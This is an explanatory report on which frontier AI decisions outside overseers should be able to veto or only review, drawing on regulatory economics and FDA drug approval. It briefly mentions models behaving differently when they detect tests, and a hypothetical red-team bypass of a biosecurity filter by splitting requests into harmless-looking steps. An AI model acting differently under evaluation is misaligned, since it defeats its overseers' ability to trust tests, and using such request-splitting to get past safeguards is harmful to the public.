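# Which frontier AI decisions external overseers should be able to veto, and which they should only review

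## The decisions and the four kinds of outside power

Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Four of their decisions matter a great deal to people outside the company: whether to start or continue training a model, whether to accept the argument that it is safe, whether to deploy it, and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make it up). The developer's own managers mostly make these decisions. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about which of them an external overseer, meaning a person or body outside that management, should be able to veto. For the others, it may be enough that the overseer can demand changes, give an opinion or examine the decision later.

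In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a compulsory government test that could not block a release, and Anthropic proposed one that could (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). On 2 August, the European Union's AI Office gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system in the United States, run under a framework that the administration had not published.

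### Four decisions in the life of a model

Developers begin training a model by exposing it to an enormous body of text, images or other data. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then alternate between further training and tests until the model meets their specifications. The decision to start training is based on the least information of the four. Developers know how much computing power and data they plan to use and how their earlier models turned out, but they have no new model to test yet, and new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

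The decision to continue is better informed, because developers can test a half-trained model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) builds on this. It is the safety chapter of a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it run light evaluations at "trigger points", which they can choose by elapsed time, computing power used or stage of development. Somebody could also halt development at each of these points.

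Before putting the model to use, the developer has to decide whether it is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Accepting it means treating the argument as good enough to act on, and the developer has to decide again whenever the model, its safeguards or its intended use changes. There are plenty of test results by this stage, but it is unclear how much they are worth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and it notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

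Signatories of the European code carry out a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market, and they decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria from their own safety framework. The framework must also describe whether outside actors, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, and by what process. A company could use this description to give an outside actor a veto or to state that outsiders have no influence.

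Deployment means putting the model to use, either internally by the company's own staff or publicly by customers through an app or a programming interface. Outsiders know least about internal deployment. Public deployment produces new kinds of evidence, such as complaints, incidents and records of attempted misuse. The company still runs the model on machines it controls, so it can tighten a filter or withdraw the service if that evidence shows a problem.

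AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), they blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment, and their behaviour in operation is hard to predict from earlier tests alone. A single approval at launch therefore covers less than it seems to.

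The last decision is weight release. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. A developer that has sold access to a model for some months before considering release may know the model well, but it cannot know what strangers will turn it into. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that published weights cannot be recalled, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring.

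Some models never reach the fourth decision, and some developers take the third and fourth on the same day, but an outside body can still treat them separately. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses a scheme of "approval regulation" that requires separate approval for training, weight release and access through a programming interface. A regulator could then let a company train a model and sell access to it, but forbid it to publish the weights.

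### What happens after a no, and after silence

You can tell the four kinds of outside power apart by what happens if the overseer says no and what happens if the overseer says nothing.

| Power | The overseer says no | The overseer says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, as an approval requirement | The decision does not take effect | The decision does not take effect |
| Veto, as a stop power | The decision does not take effect, or its effect ends | The decision goes ahead |
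| Binding review | The developer must make specified corrections or accept conditions, and may then proceed | The decision goes ahead as planned |
| Advisory comment | The developer may proceed anyway | The decision goes ahead |
| After-the-fact audit | The decision has already taken effect; publication, penalties or later correction may follow | The decision stands |

A veto is the power to stop a decision from taking effect, and the developer cannot override it. Its two forms differ only in what happens when the overseer has not acted (right-hand column). If the overseer is slow or understaffed, the developer has to wait under an approval requirement, whereas under a stop power the decision goes ahead and the public bears any risk the overseer has not examined.

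Approval regulation as Mark and Scher describe it belongs to the first form, since companies must demonstrate safety before they get permission to market anything. The European arrangement is closer to the second. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories of the code submit a report on the model to the AI Office before placing it on the market, but they decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. Christoph lists three powers the Office can then use, from weakest to strongest: demanding information, evaluating the model directly, and requiring measures. Requiring mitigations is binding review, while ordering that the model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled is a stop power that extends to products already on sale. The European Commission regards technical talks with developers as its first tool and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not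 enough.

Under binding review, an overseer may only set conditions, but it can effectively veto a decision by setting one that nobody can meet, such as proof that no user will ever misuse the model. A workable test is whether the developer could comply and still carry out some version of its decision. If so, the power is binding review, however burdensome the condition.

Refusals also differ in how long they last. Some are delays, which end by themselves. A permanent refusal has no expiry date, though the developer can usually come back with a changed model or better evidence. In June 2026 the US government slowed and narrowed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without refusing it. It asked OpenAI to stagger the release, with officials approving access customer by customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026).

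### One disagreement under each power

Suppose a developer plans to give the public access to a new model on 1 March, and the overseer thinks its safeguards against biological misuse are weak. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The developer in this example has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for suspicious use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second update of that year, calls this layered approach "defence-in-depth".

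The overseer's testers get past the filter by breaking one dangerous request into harmless-looking steps. The developer replies that its monitoring would catch anyone who tried this, and that such a person would still need a laboratory, materials and skill. Both positions are defensible, because splitting up requests still works on some systems and experts find it difficult to assess how much the practical obstacles hold people back.

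Under an approval requirement, the model stays closed on 1 March and afterwards until the overseer signs. The developer must either strengthen the filter or win the argument about laboratories. The model also stays closed if the overseer's two biologists are busy with another company's model and don't answer.

With a stop power, the overseer has to act by 1 March. If it does, the result is the same. If it misses the date because the biologists are busy, the model is released on schedule with the weakness still in it.

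Under binding review, the overseer can order the developer to make the filter read whole conversations instead of single messages, and to give detailed laboratory instructions only to verified institutions. The developer may think this is a waste of money, but it complies and releases the model on 20 March. The overseer may still believe that the public should not have the repaired system, but it can do nothing more unless it can name a further correction.

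An overseer that can only advise sends the developer a memorandum. The developer's engineers may find it convincing and fix the filter, or the managers may read the memorandum and still release the model unchanged on 1 March. Its influence depends on who else sees it. A published warning is awkward to ignore, and a court may consider a warning on file if someone is later harmed.

An after-the-fact audit lets the launch go ahead. In September the auditor finds in the records that forty accounts got past the filter. It publishes the finding, a regulator fines the developer, and the developer fixes the flaw. The auditor knows far more in September than anybody knew in February, including whether the monitoring caught those forty users. If the monitoring caught them, the audit has settled the dispute with little harm to anyone. If it missed them and one had a laboratory, the finding comes too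 late to stop that user.

### Borderline cases

A compulsory test with a deadline is advisory comment with a waiting period if the company can release its model whatever the result. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government centre that tests frontier models. In the text that Khan reproduces and annotates, companies would have to hand over their most capable models before release, and CAISI would evaluate them and recommend mitigations but could not refuse a release. If CAISI objected, the company could still go ahead, provided it published the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan calls this arrangement "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement", a red team being a group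 that attacks a system on purpose to find its faults.

If CAISI could refuse release before the deadline, the test would be a stop power. If release also had to wait whenever CAISI ran late, it would be an approval requirement. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which would give a slow overseer more time without letting it block a model indefinitely by doing nothing.

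An auditor whose bad report drives away customers is harder to classify. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent experts with access to confidential information to check developers' safety claims and practices, and they expect the results to influence corporate customers, government purchasers and insurers. If a damning report led several banks to cancel their contracts and the developer then withdrew the model, the outcome would resemble a veto. But the banks would have brought it about, and if they had kept their contracts, the auditor could have done nothing more. The four definitions describe what an overseer is allowed to do, and an overseer with little formal power can still have a great deal of influence.

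Matters change once somebody attaches a rule to the report. A government that buys only from companies with a clean audit has given itself a veto over its own purchases, and the auditor supplies the no. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework*, goes further. One of the grounds on which a government agency could prohibit new deployments would be an independent evaluator's finding that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. As an optional safeguard against overreach, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. An evaluator who cannot stop anything alone would then provide the reason for stopping it. (Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for work throughout development and deployment. An audit before release whose findings the developer may ignore counts here as advisory comment.)

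A board that can only postpone a release, say for up to thirty days, has a veto for that period and an advisory role afterwards. The value of that power depends on what can be done during the delay. In the invented case, thirty days might be enough to repair the filter, but would almost certainly not be enough to find out whether a novice could use the model's answers. Some delays exist to bring in another decision-maker. Anthropic's framework contemplates provisional remedies against an imminent catastrophic risk, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. A board that could renew its own postponement without limit would in effect hold a full veto.

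### What makes an overseer external

An overseer's independence from the developer is separate from its power. A committee close to the company may hold a complete veto, while an institute with no ties to it can only offer opinions. Independence depends on who appoints and dismisses the overseer, who pays it, and who controls its access to the evidence.

Government agencies are usually the furthest removed from the developer. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand access to a model, including its source code, backed by fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an agency that is distant from developers may still be close to politicians. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff of the US testing centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,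 had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department.

The UK AI Security Institute is also a government body, but it tests models with the developers' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, September 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give the institute their new models to test. Such a body can reach its own conclusions about a model, but only if the developer gives it access.

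Private auditors have access, but the company that grants it normally also chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and randomly assigning highly rated ones to developers, so that companies cannot choose a lenient one. Khan questions whether a private market is necessary, since there are only about five frontier developers and government staff could assess them directly. Few people outside those companies have the experience these staff would need, so Khan also wants rules on recusal and conflicts of interest.

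Boards that a developer shares with a business partner are closer to the developer. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lists a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft among the arrangements OpenAI described in 2023. Microsoft's members sat outside OpenAI's management, but Microsoft was selling products built on OpenAI's models.

The body closest to the developer that still counts as external is a committee of the developer's parent, such as a nonprofit or holding company that controls it. The committee's members may have no management job at the developer, and the parent's rules may let them veto a release. But the parent may also appoint them, pay them and own shares that would lose value if they vetoed one.

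## When a veto does more good than harm

An overseer that can block a decision may prevent a disaster, but it may also keep a useful and harmless model from the public. The case for running that risk has five premises:

1. Some decisions cause harm that nobody can undo or compensate.
2. The developer bears too little of that harm.
3. Later penalties do not deter enough.
4. An outsider can tell dangerous decisions from safe ones well enough.
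5. No weaker power would achieve the same.

If any of these is false for a decision, the case for a veto over it fails, though another form of oversight may still be worthwhile.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Economists first worked out the value of caution about irreversible steps when studying land and wildlife. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs will, in important cases, justify some restriction of the activity that causes them. This is because people who wait may learn something that they could not use if they had already cut down the forest.

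Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights brings benefits worth 10 in the first year. In the second year it brings either further benefits worth 20 (a 90 percent chance) or harm worth 150 (a 10 percent chance). Publishing now is worth 10 + 18 − 15 = 13 on average, which looks better than never publishing. But if researchers will know by the end of the first year which case is true, the developer can wait and publish only if the model is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 on average. If nobody learns anything during the year, waiting only loses the first year's benefits, which lowers the average value to 3.

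A delay is only as valuable as the information it brings, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* also notes. Irreversibility alone does not justify delay. If the first year's benefits were worth 16 instead of 10, publishing immediately would be right despite the risk. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's similar point that irreversibility reduces an action's net benefits, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual.

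The word "irreversible" is ambiguous. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. This applies to the losses a veto causes too. If a vetoed model would have helped a laboratory find a treatment a year sooner, the patients who died in that year are a permanent loss. The premise about irreversibility still holds if it is about degree, meaning how much of the harm somebody can still prevent once the trouble shows. That is usually a good deal for a service that the company runs itself, and very little for published weights.

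The problem is harder when only the risky step produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for taking at least part of the step, as in drilling exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea. But they add that it matters how much of the step is necessary, and that separate research can often provide the information. With AI, researchers can try to strip a model's safeguards in a closed laboratory before anyone publishes the model, but records of real misuse come only from real users. A developer can gather many of those records by first selling access, which it can later withdraw.

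### Who bears the harm, and what penalties can reach

If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. The developer may lose customers and some of its reputation. Without outside oversight, the developer therefore has too little reason to be careful.

But outsiders also receive benefits that the developer cannot charge for. A biologist who pays a small subscription and discovers a drug gives the developer almost none of the drug's value. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) analyzes such activities, where society gains more than the company does. Such a company may release too little. This is a good reason to treat a wrongful refusal as a serious loss, but a veto applies to one decision at a time, so it does not justify letting through a particular model that would do great harm.

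Courts might be able to restore the missing incentive by making the developer pay for harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell gives four factors for choosing between liability and advance regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), formally models the first three.

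In that model a company spends money on care, which lowers the chance of an accident. Society wants it to weigh this spending against the full harm, h. The company weighs it against what it expects to pay, which is

q × min(h, y)

where q is the chance that someone sues after an accident and y is the company's assets. With invented figures, a company that owns 200, could cause harm of 1,000 and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit will take as much care as if the harm were 100.

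If half the culprits escape, a legislature could have courts double the damages for those who are caught, but courts cannot collect more than a company owns. The largest developers are rich, so penalties may be enough for a leak of customer data or a defamatory answer. They are much weaker against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, or against harm that nobody can trace. Shavell notes that even a large firm may be able to do more harm than it can pay for, and that lawsuits often fail when harm is widely dispersed or its source is unclear. The source of an attack carried out with downloaded weights could easily be unclear, because the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

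Courts can also err in the opposite direction. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that courts' mistakes make liability unpredictable, which discourages companies from doing useful work. They propose setting a safety standard in advance, with lower penalties or none for companies that comply. So unreliable courts are a reason to want some check beforehand.

That check need not be a veto over individual AI models, though. In Shavell's analysis, the regulator sets one standard that every company must meet before it starts, because the regulator cannot see how risky each company is. The best such standard suits a company of average risk, so it is too strict for safer companies and too lenient for more dangerous ones. An overseer that judged each AI model separately could do better, but only if it could find out how risky each one was.

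### What an outsider can know

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the classic reason for doubt. Much useful knowledge is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are half empty. Nobody can pass this knowledge up to a central board, because it does not fit into statistics. The engineers who trained a model know many things of this kind that an overseer reading their report does not, such as which tests looked odd and which fixes were hurried.

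Hayek conceded, however, that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though he warned that somebody must still choose them well. Whether an AI model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is largely a scientific question. Government testers may even know more about it than the developer does, perhaps from classified work on weapons. Shavell extends his economic model to cover a regulator who knows about part of the risk when companies do not. If the companies underestimate that part, liability alone works even worse. How urgently several hundred businesses need the AI model by March is much more like Hayek's shipping example. An overseer can therefore judge a few named dangers better than it can judge whether a model is good for society overall.

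In 1980, David Collingridge described a problem of timing. Early in a technology's life, people can control it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from his book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For AI overseers, this means a veto may come too early to be well informed or too late to be useful.

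Collingridge advised keeping options open and making decisions easy to correct. An overseer following that advice should usually let a reversible step go ahead and learn from it, and save vetoes for steps that would prevent later correction. Legislators can also create a power before overseers need to use it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support among the things control requires. A legislature can put much of this in place before anyone knows which model will be dangerous. Doing so would make later control easier but would not improve the tests.

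In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that the company favoured disclosure rules in 2023 and 2024 because the form of the risks was still unclear. Experience with its own voluntary safety policy also supported this approach. Amodei writes that, under a fixed list of requirements, 95 percent of the compliance effort would very likely go to items of little importance, while some of the biggest risks would be missing from the list. He now thinks the risks are definite enough for a government to block or reverse releases on four grounds: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would accelerate the other three.

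The essay's main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed security specialists. Amodei also expects serious biological risks, but doesn't claim that they have arrived. Mythos is good evidence that a model can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that testers can tell dangerous models from safe ones before release, as a veto requires. The best argument against this premise remains the gap between test results and behaviour in real use, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

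### Whether a weaker power would do

In the earlier example of the leaky filter, binding review was enough, though it caused a nineteen-day delay. A veto would have helped only if the overseer thought even the repaired system was too dangerous. Most disputes about safeguards are probably similar, and anyone who wants a veto has to explain why a list of corrections would not be enough.

A veto may do more good than harm when the overseer cannot order a useful correction, either because none exists yet or because the overseer cannot identify what is wrong. If strangers can remove every known safeguard from published weights, ordering the developer to add safeguards achieves little, and the overseer can only allow publication or stop it. Testers may also have good reason to distrust a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, without knowing what the developer should change.

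Shavell's results show that advance control and later penalties can complement each other. Liability alone is best if companies are certain to be sued and can pay in full for the harm. Regulation alone is enough if lawsuits are very unlikely or companies' assets are very small compared with the harm. Between these extremes, using both is best, and the advance standard can be lower than it would be without liability because the threat of damages pushes the riskier companies to do more than the minimum. By the same reasoning, an overseer backed by serious audits and penalties can refuse less often.

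### A condition for adding a veto

An overseer can approve a dangerous step or refuse a safe one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies how these errors combine when several people judge the same project. If a project needs two approvals, and each approver accepts it with the same probability, the chance that it gets through is that probability squared. A developer's managers are already one approver, and an overseer with a veto is a second. Suppose each accepts 90 percent of good projects and 40 percent of bad ones. Adding the overseer reduces the share of bad projects that get through from 40 to 16 percent, but raises the share of good projects refused from 10 to 19 percent.

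Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the chance that a proposed step is dangerous, and H the harm it would do if nobody intervened. If overseers can only audit the step, a later correction prevents a share r of the harm, so the expected loss is p(1 − r)H.

An overseer with a veto refuses a dangerous step with probability s. A refusal prevents a share d of the remaining harm, which may be less than all of it because a similar model may be available elsewhere. On average, the veto therefore prevents p·s·d·(1 − r)·H of harm.

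Against this stand two costs. Steps are safe with probability 1 − p, and the overseer wrongly refuses a safe one with probability f, at a cost of B each time. Every review also costs K, whatever the outcome. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), a later paper by Sah and Stiglitz, mentions both the working hours that collective decisions consume and the delays in reaching agreement. Adding a veto therefore beats audit alone when

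**p · s · d · (1 − r) · H > (1 − p) · f · B + K**

The following figures are invented. Suppose one step in fifty is dangerous (p = 0.02) and would do 1,000 units of harm. The overseer catches 60 percent of dangerous steps (s = 0.6) and wrongly refuses 10 percent of safe ones (f = 0.1). Each wrong refusal counts as 20 units of harm and each review as 1. The right-hand side is then 0.98 × 0.1 × 20 + 1 = 2.96 in every case, and only r and d vary.

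| Step | r | d | Harm avoided | Costs | Net gain from a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A service that the developer can switch off | 0.9 | 1 | 1.20 | 2.96 | −1.76 |
| Published weights, no equal model available | 0 | 1 | 12.00 | 2.96 | +9.04 |
| Published weights, an equal model already public | 0 | 0.2 | 2.40 | 2.96 | −0.56 |

With the same skill and the same fear of harm, the overseer does good in one case and damage in the other two. These results depend on how often releases are dangerous. With everything else unchanged, a veto over the service would start to do more good than harm if about 4.8 percent of such releases were dangerous. For published weights with no equal, the threshold is about 0.5 percent.

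The overseer's skill also matters. An overseer that refused every publication of weights would catch every dangerous one, but on these figures it would still lose 0.6 per decision. Adding a second overseer as good as the first, at the same cost, would raise the gain on published weights from 9.04 to 11.08. A third would lower it to 10.41, because the added wrong refusals and review costs would outweigh the extra harm avoided. The second adds that much only if the two make independent mistakes, and overseers who read the same company report are likely to miss the same things.

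The weakest point of the calculation is H, the harm. If we set it at a million instead of a thousand, even an overseer that decides by coin toss appears to do a great deal of good. The result then depends almost entirely on a guess about a catastrophe that has not happened. Disagreements about AI vetoes are often about the values of H and p, which the formula cannot determine.

### What the formula leaves out

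The formula assumes a fixed supply of dangerous steps, but developers will change what they submit once someone can refuse it. Sah and Stiglitz found that approvers set a lower bar when they expect a second check than when their decision is final. In one of their worked cases, the best arrangement is for one office to apply the most lenient standard and the other to do all the strict screening. A developer could become lenient in the same way, expecting the overseer to catch anything serious.

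On the invented figures, this would cancel the whole gain from a veto over published weights if the share of dangerous submissions rose from 2 to about 4.3 percent. A developer might also leave awkward results out of its evidence, or move risky work to a stage that needs no approval. But a developer that fears a refusal may instead test harder beforehand and drop its worst ideas. If the dangerous share fell to 1 percent, the gain would rise from about 9 to about 13. We can't tell from the theory which response will be stronger.

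The overseer's error rates can also change. Sah and Stiglitz found that a worse mix of projects favoured requiring two approvals when error rates were held constant, but their worked example gave the opposite result when approvers could adjust their standards to the mix.

The formula also treats a refusal as final, whereas a delay during which testers learn something has the extra value that Arrow and Fisher identified, and the loss may also be smaller than B. But an approval requirement makes every safe model wait, so K has to include the value of the lost time as well as the testers' salaries. The formula also omits the benefits that a dangerous model would have brought to honest users, unless H is the harm left after subtracting them. It doesn't account for the possibility that officials use a veto to favour one company over another, which Amodei's proposal tries to guard against by limiting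 the grounds for refusal.

### Four tests

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely for a real model, but it is often possible to tell whether one is close to zero. The terms on the left-hand side are multiplied together, so a value near zero for any of them removes most of the benefit, even if the others are large. This gives four tests to apply to each decision.

- **Can anyone undo the step?** If the developer can stop most of the harm after the first signs of trouble, r is high and an audit with quick correction does most of the work.
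- **Does the harm fall on outsiders?** A company that would suffer the harm itself, or would certainly pay for it, has already screened out most of its dangerous plans. The chance p is then small before the overseer sees anything.
- **Can the overseer judge the step at that moment?** The overseer must catch a good share of dangerous steps without refusing many safe ones. A body that refuses both at the same rate has power but no useful knowledge.
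- **Would refusal prevent the harm?** If others will take the same step anyway, d is low, and the refusal mainly costs the public the benefits of one more model.

A decision that passes all four tests is a candidate for a veto, provided that wrong refusals would not do too much harm and the review itself would not be too burdensome. Why a decision fails helps to show what to use instead. If the decision is reversible, a later audit may be enough. If the overseer cannot yet judge it, a right to demand evidence or corrections may be more useful than a right to refuse.

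## Approval of drugs and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can veto a new drug in two ways. A company may start testing the drug on people if the agency doesn't object within thirty days, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. Aircraft makers also need approval before they sell an aircraft, though their own employees carry out many of the checks. Both systems are old enough that researchers have counted some of their mistakes.

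### From the first volunteer to the pharmacy

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), the application takes effect thirty days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The agency can let the trial begin sooner.

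Trials usually have three phases. In phase 1 a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug while doctors look for harmful effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it on patients, and phase 3 on many more, normally against a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then submits an application to sell the drug, which can run to 100,000 pages, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020). The FDA either approves the drug for particular uses and doses or refuses, and if its reviewers are late, the drug stays off the market until they decide.

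A hold is therefore a stop power, and marketing approval is an approval requirement. The FDA explained its lighter treatment of trials in its 1987 rewrite of the rules, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. It limited its review of phase 1 plans to the safety of the volunteers because it wanted to remove obstacles to innovation at that stage, and it accepted that a few badly designed studies would go ahead as a result. In phases 2 and 3 it can also stop a study that is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives", but it deliberately put the burden of showing this on itself.

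Some companies wanted 48 hours' notice of a hold, or a right to exhaust their appeals before any hold unrelated to safety took effect. The FDA refused because its reviewers already had little time in the thirty-day review period, but it agreed to explain each hold in writing within thirty days of imposing it. It can also limit a hold to one unqualified investigator and let the others continue.

The four tests give much the same division. Early in a trial, doctors watch a small number of people who have agreed to take part, and can stop the doses at the first sign of trouble. The FDA also has little to judge by, since nobody may have taken the drug before. The trial produces the missing information, much like the exploratory oil wells that Fisher and Hanemann discuss. After approval, millions of people may take the drug without anyone watching them closely, but by then the agency has the trial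 results. (A research ethics committee must approve the trial as well.)

Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale without the FDA's approval unless the agency refused it within a time limit. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas) gives the limit as 60 days, and *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) as at most 180. Congress removed the limit after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had used its power to refuse drugs to keep thalidomide off the American market, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, which the agency barely supervised at the time.

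### The drugs that did not arrive

The 1962 law also required companies to prove that a drug works. Previously, they only had to show that it was safe. Peltzman tried to measure what patients lost as a result. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs containing a single compound that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

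Such a fall might have happened anyway, so Peltzman built a statistical model of drug introductions from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For later years, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the law. The United States also fell behind Britain, introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. After subtracting the money that patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, Peltzman estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

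Grabowski and colleagues object that the model accounts only for demand, so the shortfall includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. They list several possibilities. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Safety testing was becoming more sophisticated and expensive, and companies might have adopted it without a law. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott, whom they quote, thought the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

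These are good reasons to doubt that the law caused the whole decline, but they do not support the idea that it mainly removed bad drugs. Grabowski and colleagues report that, in Peltzman's evidence from three groups of medical experts, ineffective drugs made up less than 10 percent of new drugs both before and after 1962.

Peltzman attributed the missing drugs to the cost of complying with the law, so many of them probably never reached an FDA reviewer. In the formula for adding a veto, K, the cost of review, therefore has to include the loss from projects that companies abandon because the tests are too expensive. An agency's list of refusals would leave out nearly all of this loss.

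However, this evidence bears less directly on vetoes than it seems to. In a single law, Congress changed the default from approval to refusal, raised the standard of proof and tightened control of trials, so nobody can tell from the combined effect what the change of default did alone. Peltzman's article also leaves out drug safety, so its estimate does not count injuries that the law prevented.

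Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unproven remedies outside the FDA's jurisdiction, a harm that Peltzman did not count. Mulligan uses the wait for COVID-19 vaccines as an example and estimates that their accelerated approval in 2020 brought enormous net benefits.

### Approvals against the clock

After complaints about slow reviews, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in 1992, and in return the agency promised faster decisions. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the law to 9.9 months in the latest period it covered, which ended in 2022. Under the fee program, the agency had targets of ten months for an ordinary application and six for a priority one.

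In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before these deadlines had more problems later. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the gap in the share of drugs with later problems narrowed from 11 percentage points (14 versus 3 percent) to 10 (15 versus 5 percent). The corrected percentages represent about thirteen drugs with problems in one group and eleven in the other, so a few disputed warnings could change the result.

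Others have since repeated the exercise with different drugs and different measures of harm. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used the FDA's internal database. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, also counted the agency's milder safety announcements. Cohen and colleagues looked at informal deadlines, such as the end of the year. (A boxed warning is the most serious kind that the FDA puts on a drug's label.)

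| Study | Drugs | Harm counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues, corrected | 314, approved 1993–2005 | Boxed warnings and withdrawals | 15 percent near the deadline, 5 percent otherwise |
| Schick and colleagues | 219, submitted from November 1997 and launched by 2009 | Boxed warnings and safety withdrawals | No link with the timing of the review |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, approved 2001–2010 | The same, plus safety announcements | 1.9 times the rate near the deadline |
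| Cohen and colleagues | American and European approvals | Reports of adverse effects | About 20 percent more for drugs approved in December |

The link between deadlines and later safety problems is probably real, but it is modest and depends on what one counts. Speed itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many later safety events as the rest, perhaps because reviewers finish easy cases quickly.

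The drugs still under review at the deadline may also simply be the difficult ones. Cohen and colleagues found, however, that the drugs in their December approvals were no more novel than others. Nor did companies seem to time their applications to get a hurried review. The effect was stronger in years when a larger share of approvals fell in December, which fits their explanation that officials were hurrying to finish pending reviews before the end of the year.

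One rough estimate is that rushed drug reviews cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. It rests on reports that name a drug as the main suspect in a death, which is weak evidence that the drug caused it. The researchers had no data on the patients whom the drugs helped, so they acknowledge that the extra approvals might do good overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

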